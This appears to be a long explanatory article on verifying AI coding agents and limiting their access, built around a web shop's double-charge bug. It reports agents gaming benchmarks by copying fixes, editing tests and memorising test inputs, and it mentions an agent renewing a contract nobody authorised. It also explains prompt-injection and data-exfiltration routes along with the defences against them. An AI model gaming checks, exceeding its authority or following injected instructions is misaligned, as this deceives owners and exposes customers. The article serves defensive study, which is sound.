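An agent can also pass without changing the tests if it can find somebody else's answer. SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a project from before developers fixed a bug, along with the git history of earlier versions. In September 2025, it became known that some copies also contained later versions, including the fixes, and that agents had been reading them.

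On the programmers' forum Hacker News, members of the SWE-bench team called this "simply a classic bug". They had written code to remove the later history, but it missed some. They patched the code and said the problem seemed to affect only more recent models. Jain adds in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench now strips the later history from its copies and did further cleaning in early 2026.

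Agents can also find fixes on the web. Jain describes a study by Cursor, which sells a coding agent, that used copies made before SWE-bench's repair. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Opus had copied the fix almost word for word from the public web in 57% of them and had taken it from the git history in 9%.

Even an ordinary check could lead an agent to the answer. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of a program already installed on the machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

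When Cursor removed the history and blocked almost all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The auditor had judged that Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32% rather than 73.0%, so it could usually have worked out the fixes it copied. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

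Several newer models don't search the git history for a fix, at least in one test. In the software part of *CheatBench*, the git history contained the fix, but the request implied that the agent should do its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never looked for the fix there, but Claude Fable 5.1 did in 10% of tasks and Kimi K3 in 53%. Astra cheated in 90% of the mathematics tasks, so its result on the software tasks isn't evidence of general restraint.

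Looking up a known fix is often right in ordinary work. The shop's owner would be pleased if the agent found that another developer had already solved the double charge. But before leaving the agent unsupervised, the owner needs to know how it would handle a bug that nobody has solved, and a benchmark score that depends on copied fixes provides little evidence of that.

### A web benchmark with its answers online

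Anthropic found a similar problem in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some answers had leaked onto pages that the model could open. According to a March 2026 correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way when several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the pages with the leaked answers and reran those questions. Opus still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

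Anthropic made the same correction for Sonnet 4.6, which answered 5 of its 11 flagged questions correctly on the second run. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both changes are tiny, but the original detection method had missed these cases. A blocklist covers only known leaks and has to be updated as new copies appear.

Instructions alone may not stop agents from cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs, gave Opus 4.6 open internet access and told it that cheating was forbidden. A panel of nine model judges still flagged cheating at a rate of 21%.

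### What a pass is worth when the agent can fake it

These results change how much an agent's checks can tell its owner. In the earlier example of 100 repairs, 57 of the 60 working repairs passed a test, as did 8 of the 40 broken ones. Suppose the agent can edit the test, and forces through a share *h* of the repairs that fail. If good work originally passed with probability *g* and bad work with probability *b*, the new probabilities are

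*g* + (1 − *g*)*h* and *b* + (1 − *b*)*h*

Suppose the agent makes a share *h* of failed repairs pass the test. If *h* is 29%, the rate at which Opus 4.8 cheated without notes, a repair that passes has a 77% chance of working, down from 88% without cheating. If *h* is 74%, the chance is 65%. If the agent makes every failed repair pass, all repairs pass and the chance is 60%, the same as before the test. These figures only illustrate the effect, because agents probably cheat less on ordinary tests than on impossible ones.

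More signals therefore help when producing a good reading is about as hard as doing the work, but mislead when the agent can more easily change the reading than the thing it measures. For example, an agent that counts duplicate payments in a log written by the shop's own code could remove them from the log by deleting the line of code that records them. Stripe's payment record is much harder to fake because the shop's code can't erase a charge from it. Similarly, an agent told to make a service start in under 800 milliseconds could move the "ready" message earlier without making the service start any faster. Lopopolo doesn't report Codex doing this, but we can't rule it out from a log if the agent controls what gets logged.

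An agent may also pass a check without doing the work in less obvious ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing a date-handling library. The agent noticed that the visible tests used the default settings and required a certain kind of calendar arithmetic, so it added a branch to the code to suit them. The tests pass, but other settings may still produce wrong dates. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, since it was only doing what the tests rewarded.

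### Keeping the feedback without the shortcut

An agent can get useful feedback without controlling its final grade. It can work with tests that it can read but not edit, and the harness can run a different set after the agent finishes, as *CUA-SWE* did with its hidden tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second, hidden set of tests adds. Agents were asked to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined features that the specification required to work together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the results and filter the groups.

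Agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. When the reference program was under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points. One agent, asked to write a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Searching longer for a better solution didn't reliably close the gap.

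*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without any cheating. The agent may have built features that don't work together. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. The hidden tests are useful to the owner either way, because they reveal faults that the visible ones missed.

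Hidden tests are less useful for telling cheating from honest mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that adding hidden tests improved detection little. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* did worse on complicated software, catching only 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks.

Hidden tests also have to be kept from the agent. In Cursor's study, one agent found a web page that exposed a benchmark's hidden tests, and another obtained the test files and copied an expected error message into its code. A harness that reports every hidden failure and lets the agent try again will also gradually reveal the tests. A program can pass hidden tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review agents' patches and found that the maintainers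 would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's grader.

For the checkout, the final check could be a script that the agent can't edit. After the agent finishes, the script creates a new cart in the test copy, presses "Pay" twice and counts the payments recorded in Stripe's test environment. If the script uses a different cart and amount each time, the agent can't tailor the code to a particular purchase. The agent can still learn that the script found two payments instead of one, and the easiest way to change that result is to fix the checkout.

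## How little access is enough for a useful check?

A script that presses "Pay" twice and counts the payments needs a test copy of the shop and a record of the test payments. It doesn't need the customer list or the live Stripe key, so under the rule of least privilege it shouldn't have them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the classic statement of this rule, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

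Their principle of fail-safe defaults gives a program no access until somebody grants it. If the shop's owner forgets to grant a permission that a check needs, the check fails and the owner soon finds out. If the owner instead lists what the agent may not do and forgets to mention refunds, nothing looks wrong until the agent issues one. Their principle of separation of privilege requires two separately held keys for an important action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that one deceived key holder can't do the damage alone.

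### What changes with an agent

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what access a job requires. That is fairly easy for a payroll program. But an agent investigating double charges might need the server's code, the load balancer's settings or a payment record, and nobody knows which until it starts looking. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

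OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices. It notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover renewals, and an employee would probably ask first.

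Content an agent reads can also lead it to do something other than its task, so the owner has to consider both what the task requires and everything the agent could do with its access.

Telling the agent only to look can help, as it did for most models in Shah's *LogJack* tests, but the instruction may be lost during a long run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which software that condensed agents' conversations kept an average of only 17% of the users' constraints. A read-only database login still blocks writes after the agent has lost the instruction.

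### Dangerous combinations

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. GitHub's official tool server once combined all three in a single tool. It could read public issues, which an attacker could file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code. Companies usually fix such holes in their own products by blocking the outside communication, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined from several suppliers.

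Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. The rule covers more than the trifecta because C includes changing things. An agent that deletes the order database on a stranger's instructions does serious harm without leaking any data.

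In the web shop, an agent with a disposable copy and access to the open web has A and C. One that reads customers' text in production logs but can't act or communicate has A and B. An agent can also switch pairs. For example, it could read forum posts about double charges, then lose its internet access before the harness lets it query the live logs. A planted instruction from the forum might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the logs to anyone.

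Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion involved no known attacker, and an agent with only B and C could have carried it out. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### How read-only access leaks data

Read-only access stops an agent from changing a record but not from repeating the record's contents. Willison points out that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the agent gives its user to click. Suppose a delivery note in the shop's logs tells the agent to load a picture from an attacker's site and add the customer's email address to the end of the picture's web address. If the agent does so, the request sends the email address to the attacker's server, even though the agent's tools can only read.

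For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. This stops the agent from composing an address that contains private data, but an attacker who controls a page on the permitted list can still obtain a small amount. If that page has 16 links, the agent's choice of link conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Five choices can distinguish 16⁵ = 1,048,576 messages, enough to reveal any six-digit login code. Stealing a customer list this way would take much longer.

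Asking a person to approve outgoing messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI notes that approval can't undo the fact that the agent has read sensitive records, or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. In ordinary use, an agent on the owner's computer may also send what it reads to the company that runs the model. The data then leaves the shop, though the owner may be comfortable with that.

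Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring the program can't release it. An owner who grants read-only access often wants confinement too, and has to arrange it separately.

### Copies and filtered records

A disposable copy with its own logs gives an agent almost all the evidence about how a change behaves there. The agent can press "Pay" a thousand times or crash the server halfway through a payment without affecting customers. The copy should contain no real orders or live keys and have no network route to production. Otherwise an agent could repeat the July mistake of treating a live database as a disposable one.

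If the copy lacks the fault, the owner can try applying the load balancer's live settings to it. The agent might then be able to reproduce the keyless retries without access to production.

An isolated copy protects production only until someone deploys the code an agent wrote there. OpenAI describes a repository containing instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. It recommends letting the agent propose a change but not merge it, and using repository rules to block the package.

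When the agent does need production records, it rarely needs every field. To find the load balancer's retries, it needs the number of payment requests per order, the component that sent each one, and whether the request had a key. A prepared query can return those fields and omit names and delivery notes. The agent then can't alter the records or read a stranger's instructions in them. However, the query won't reveal the cause if it's in a field nobody thought to include. Harmless-looking fields can also reveal more together than separately. For example, the time and amount of an order may identify a customer whose name is missing. Booth and colleagues list the sensitivity of combined data as an open question.

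Some systems hide text from the model without deleting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one called FIDES, which labels information by its trustworthiness and sensitivity and can store a tool's output as a variable instead of showing it to the model. This is useful when the agent only has to move a value, but it wouldn't help an agent that has to read the text to diagnose a fault.

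### Keys the model never sees

Anthropic once ran Claude's generated code in the same container as the credentials it used. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the credentials for outside services to a vault that the container can't reach. Claude now sends requests to a proxy, which fetches the right credential, calls the service and returns the result.

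The agent can see everything it could see before, but it can't copy the key into a file or send it to an attacker. It can still misuse the key through the proxy. If the shop's proxy held an ordinary Stripe key and accepted any request, a deceived agent could issue a refund without seeing the key. A restricted key that can only read payments would prevent this.

Anthropic cautions that narrow permissions depend on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that this assumption may fail as models improve. This is a good reason to use a vault, but the shop still needs narrow permissions because a vault alone doesn't limit what a key can do.

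OpenAI also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and service. An expired key is of little use to someone who finds it in an old project folder. But expiry offers little protection against an agent that acts immediately. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took only nine seconds. Stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. OpenAI warns that another service may still hold a valid token after the task ends, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already in progress.

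### An evaluator that can't edit

An evaluator agent needs less access than the agent that writes the code, because it doesn't have to fix anything. In the shop, it could read the code, operate a disposable copy and run the prepared log query, but not edit the program, its tests or the live system. These restrictions prevent it from making bad work pass by changing the tests, and reduce the harm if it reads hostile text.

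The harness can enforce part of this automatically. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes checking that an agent passes on only permissions it already has, which stops an evaluator from gaining powers that the builder lacks. The owner still has to remove the builder's editing permissions from the evaluator's set.

The evaluator can still cause harm if it reads an instruction planted in the logs and repeats it in its report to the builder, which can edit code. The harness could limit the report to fixed fields, such as "payments found: 2". The builder would then see no planted text, but it would also lose any explanation of the fault, and a deceived evaluator could still report the wrong number.

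### Checking commands and outgoing traffic

A harness can also let an agent observe widely while checking each of the agent's actions before it happens. In Progent, one of the systems that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* surveys, a model drafts rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary software applies them to every call. Expanding the agent's privileges requires approval. The arguments matter because the same database tool may be able to both count payments and delete them. An audit cited in the survey found that three agent frameworks all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of individual calls by default.

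Fixed rules are good at blocking a known kind of action, such as any refund. They would probably have missed the subscription renewal, which was from an approved supplier and for an acceptable amount. A model that compares the action with the user's request might catch it, and this approach is becoming common. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that Anthropic made auto mode, which includes such a check, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. But the checking model can make mistakes. OpenAI calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically.

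Limiting outgoing traffic closes most routes for stolen data while still letting the agent read local files and logs. The UT Austin slides advise users to decide which outside service and credential the task requires. In the shop, that might be only Stripe. With this limit, the agent can still delete files inside the sandbox, but it can't look up an error message on a forum.

An agent can also send data to the wrong person through a permitted service. If the agent may contact Stripe with any key, an attacker could plant a key to their own Stripe account and have the agent store customers' details there. The traffic would still go to an approved address. A proxy that always supplies the shop's own key would prevent this, so these controls work better together.

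### Recording what happened

Owners can also discover too late that an agent had more access than it needed, or that a restriction stopped working partway through a task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google, argues that logs of tool calls miss much of this. They don't show when the harness dropped a user's constraint from a summary or when it saved a stranger's text as a trusted memory.

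The researchers had the harness make a record whenever information moved between the agent's prompt, its history, its long-term memory and the outside world. Each record includes the source of the information, how far to trust it and, for an action, the approval that allowed it. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous record, so if someone alters an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The agent can't write to the store that holds the records.

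One test used 240 simulated runs, half with planted faults such as a hostile observation or a reused approval. Full records revealed 98.3% of the faults, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone, and neither raised a false alarm on the normal runs. Most of the simple record-keeping steps took a median of 12 to 22 millionths of a second. Checks that need another model are much slower, and screenshots take up far more space than text.

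The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so the 98.3% doesn't estimate how many problems the system would catch in real work. An attacker may also find a route that the harness doesn't record. Still, the result shows that an owner who keeps only tool calls will have trouble finding out why an agent did something. Fuller records could also show which permissions the agent never used, so the owner could remove them before the next task.

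Recording customers' data creates another place it can leak from. The researchers suggest storing codes for most items and keeping the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes the misuse of legitimate tools, leaked credentials that let agents act beyond their intended scope, and polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes beyond least privilege, which limits access, because an agent that runs one query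 and stops is safer than one that uses the same login unsupervised all night.

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends sandboxes, strict limits on tools, approval for individual actions, and tokens tied to a particular workflow. OWASP ranked "excessive agency" sixth in the 2025 edition of its separate list for language-model applications and third in the 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) reports that the new edition drew on thousands of real incidents. OWASP also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs. The ranking is a reason to take excessive access seriously, but the shop's owner can't use it to decide which permissions to grant.

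NIST hasn't settled that question either. Booth and colleagues propose a project on giving agents identities that systems can distinguish from people's, linking them to the users they act for, and recording what they do. In the shop, a separate identity would let the log service apply tighter rules to the agent than to the owner. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, although NIST had released a summary of those received. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.)

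### Access for the checkout

OpenAI suggests asking what is the most serious result an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. With a disposable copy, that might be a ruined copy. With the shop's ordinary Stripe key, it could be a payout to a thief. The owner can therefore choose access separately for each claim, instead of giving the agent one set of permissions for the whole repair:

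| Claim to verify | Observation needed | Smallest sufficient grant | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server reuses its key when it retries | Keys on both requests after a simulated timeout | Source code and a sandbox without internet access | The test covers only this cause |
| Pressing "Pay" twice charges once | Payments recorded after a double press | A disposable copy with invented customers and Stripe test keys | The copy may differ from the live shop |
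| A business customer can still place the same order twice | Two payments for two deliberate orders | The same copy, plus the owner's rule for telling the cases apart | The rule may be incomplete |
| The load balancer resends requests without keys | Requests per order, with their sender and whether each had a key | A prepared, read-only query of production logs, without customers' text | The query may omit the cause, and strangers can inflate the counts |
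| A particular order was charged twice | Stripe's payments for that order | A proxy with a read-only key that returns only their number, amounts and status | The answer reveals some of the customer's purchase history |
| The repair stops double charges for real customers | Timeouts and double charges with the old and new versions | Totals from a limited release that a person has approved | Some customers may pay twice during the trial |

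Half of these checks need no production access, and none requires giving an agent permission to charge or refund a live customer. The owner may not need the production logs either if the disposable copy reproduces the load balancer's fault.

### Testing the repair on real customers

Only a test in production can settle the last claim, because it depends on real connections and the live load balancer. The agent can prepare the release, but a person should decide whether to start it. Deployment software can then send a random 5% of checkouts to the repaired version. Comparing these with the other 95% over the same period avoids mistaking the effect of light traffic for a successful repair.

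Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop has 10,000 checkouts a day, 1% of them time out, and one timeout in ten previously led to a double charge. The trial will include about five timeouts a day. If *q* is the chance that a timeout causes a double charge, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent timeouts is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the repair does nothing, *q* is still 0.1, and the chance of seeing no double charges falls below 5% after 29 timeouts, or about six days. If the repair works half the time, *q* is 0.05, and there is still a 23% chance of seeing none in the same period. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 timeouts, or about 12 days.

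The repair could also make things worse, for instance by charging every customer twice. A separate program should watch Stripe's records and switch everyone back to the old version if double charges exceed a fixed limit, such as three in a day. A person can handle the refunds. The agent needs only the totals for each version and shouldn't be able to change the program or its limit.

Human approval can also fail. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a false entry in an assistant's memory corrupts its checks on a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment has passed, and the worker approves it, although it is fraudulent. The shop's owner should therefore see the actual payment counts as well as the agent's summary. The approval request should also state what will happen, such as "release this change to 5% of checkouts", because the owner would learn very little from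 the name of a deployment tool.

The UT Austin slides recommend making separate decisions about the plan and the result, and specifying the evidence for the second before work begins. The owner could decide in advance to wait for 59 timeouts and reject the repair if any of them causes a double charge. Approval for the trial shouldn't also cover the full release. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. The harness should therefore record that the owner's approval covers only this version, for 5% of checkouts, and can be used once.

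## What do access limits cost in completed work?

Limits on an agent's access can stop legitimate work as well as attacks. A defence that blocked every action would stop every attack and every task, so researchers have to count both completed tasks and successful attacks.

Many of these studies use AgentDojo, which *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard benchmark for prompt injection through material an agent reads. In AgentDojo, agents pay bills, book travel, post to Slack and manage email in simulated applications. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. Many of the comparisons include two defences from 2025, CaMeL and Progent.

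### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the first model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program for the task. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves outside material, the second model reads it and returns a value, such as a name or a date. The second model can't call tools or give the first one instructions.

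Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to email a refund notice to the customer who placed a particular order. The program fetches the order, has the second model extract the customer's address, and sends the notice. If the delivery note contains an instruction to send the whole customer list, the list isn't sent, because no step in the program sends it. But text in the note could cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of the customer's. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags before a tool runs.

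These checks can also block legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and act on it. Because the file is untrusted, a strict policy prevents the agent from using its contents to decide where money goes, even though the user asked for that.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's usual loop and checks every tool call against a list of rules. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds that it has to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes new rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that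 name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that rules *P* allow, a change to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

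A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

A rule change doesn't need approval if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate, measured by attack case, from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. For this test, they set Progent to approve every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. No attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules.

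### Completion with and without protection

Hempel and colleagues ran both defences on the same tasks, along with a filter that scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. These are their results, in percent, with completion measured when there was no attack:

| Protection | GPT-4.1, tasks completed | GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded | Qwen3.6-35B, tasks completed | Qwen3.6-35B, attacks succeeded |
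|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 47.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 |
| Filter | 40.1 | 9.5 | 50.5 | 2.9 |
| Progent | 78.2 | 11.5 | 82.1 | 5.4 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 0.2 | 40.4 | 0.4 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. Progent lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points and stopped fewer attacks than CaMeL. No user was available to approve blocked actions, which probably made both defences look more restrictive than they would be with a user present.

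The figures vary a lot between studies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran both systems on the full benchmark, and agents completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 59 with Progent. Progent's attack success rate was 1.0% in its developers' test and 11.5% in Hempel and colleagues' test. The developers used a different model, allowed common read-only tools from the start and left out two attacks. The ranking has varied less, with CaMeL safer and Progent completing more work.

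GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but newer models don't necessarily lose fewer tasks under CaMeL. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policy checks off, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of the runs and MiMo-v2.5 completed 70.8%. With the checks on, both completed 37.5%. A better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. The sample is small, however, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%.

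Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which completed 75% of the runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing similar policies. Randori can declare in its plan that it will rely on a particular piece of untrusted data. It also practises on a simulated bank, where it can read error messages and revise its plan freely, before running the finished plan on the real accounts. The shop's disposable copy serves much the same purpose.

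Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to rely on untrusted data, these attacks failed, but MiMo-v2.5's completion rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

Protection can also increase the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that models process per task. In *CapLite*, a November 2026 study of 15 mostly small models, agents used 28,000 tokens per task without protection, 63,400 with Progent and 93,700 with CaMeL. Of 13,935 attacks, 676 succeeded against Progent and 20 against CaMeL. The study's own defence stopped them all and used 17,100 tokens per task, but agents completed 29% of tasks under attack with it, compared with 41% with Progent.

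Filters can be a particularly bad tradeoff for a strong model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion rate from 89.5% to 54.4%. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but an attacker who rewrote the text to get past the filter still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

### Work that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly predictable. In AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, the agent has to work out what to do next as it goes. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of tasks without protection but only 6.7% with Progent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this comparison because it sets its program before the task begins. GPT-4o is old, but the problem matters for agents that check their own work, because an agent can't plan a repair before it has seen what went wrong.

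Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues built, reduces this loss of completed work by postponing some decisions. A monitor outside the sandbox allows, refuses or holds each file change and network request. Suppose an agent follows a web guide and tries to install a script that runs every time the agent saves a version of the code. Because the script may be routine or hostile, Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue on a copy where the script is installed. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and a separate model that reviews held changes can discard the script.

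On AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 completed 85.1% of tasks with the Kairos monitor, about the same as without protection, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded. When the monitor refused every uncertain action instead of holding it, completion fell to 42.7% and security did not measurably improve. How a restriction handles uncertain cases may therefore account for much of the loss in completed tasks.

Holding actions works less well when the agent needs the real result. The monitor can't delay a request that fetches information, so it has to decide at once. Later steps may also depend on a change that the monitor is still holding. On the open-ended tasks, Kairos barely affected completion without an attack, but under attack it lowered completion from 55.5% to 37.1%. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so these results come from an adapter rather than a real sandbox.

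Coding agents often work through a command line, where a rule about tools is harder to apply because one tool can run almost any command. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to this setting and found no clear security benefit from either. Progent reduced completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often with Progent (27.1%) than without it (6.5%). These results apply only to the study's own adaptations, but they suggest that a defence tested on office tasks may not work for a coding agent.

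Companies can try to recover some of the lost work by redesigning the system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that arranging cooperating agents better helps, but only up to a point. A more specific request may also help. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% where the user specified the task fully. The shop's owner can make the request more precise without removing any access.

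Completion rates can also make unrestricted agents look better than they are. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of office work in which agents often produced a correct result but also took an unauthorised action. None of these comparisons measures how many faulty repairs an agent would miss because of a restriction. To find that out, the shop's owner would have to test the agent on known bugs with and without each permission.

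### How carefully people review requests

When rules don't settle whether an action is acceptable, the harness can ask a person. This leaves the agent more options, but it interrupts the work, and the person may not look closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but that may be because they want a different design, not because the plans are dangerous.

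A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

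The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone running a live shop. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click, which would exaggerate the decline. But catching one command in seven is still too low a rate for the owner to rely on routine approvals to prevent a disaster.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode makes its agent more convenient.

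Independent evidence also suggests that reviewers become less attentive with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, so the study doesn't prove that more faulty changes got through.

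*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often such approvals turn out well.

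Asking for approval less often may therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired, though it didn't test real people. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous, and a tired reviewer who sees them all has a 5% chance of catching it. If the harness instead sends the reviewer only the ten riskiest requests, it has a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. If a fresh reviewer then has a 17% chance of catching it, the overall chance is about 15%. That is three times as high, but the dangerous request still gets through about 85% of the time.

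A sandbox can reduce permission requests without relying on a model to choose among them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox for Claude Code cut these requests by 84%. The agent could write inside its project folder without asking, while the sandbox blocked network access by default. In this case, the restriction also meant fewer interruptions. The drawback is that somebody has to configure the sandbox when a task needs something outside it.

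The same article reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to prefer watching for trouble over approving each step. This approach can work on a disposable copy, but it is too slow to stop a permanent deletion in production.

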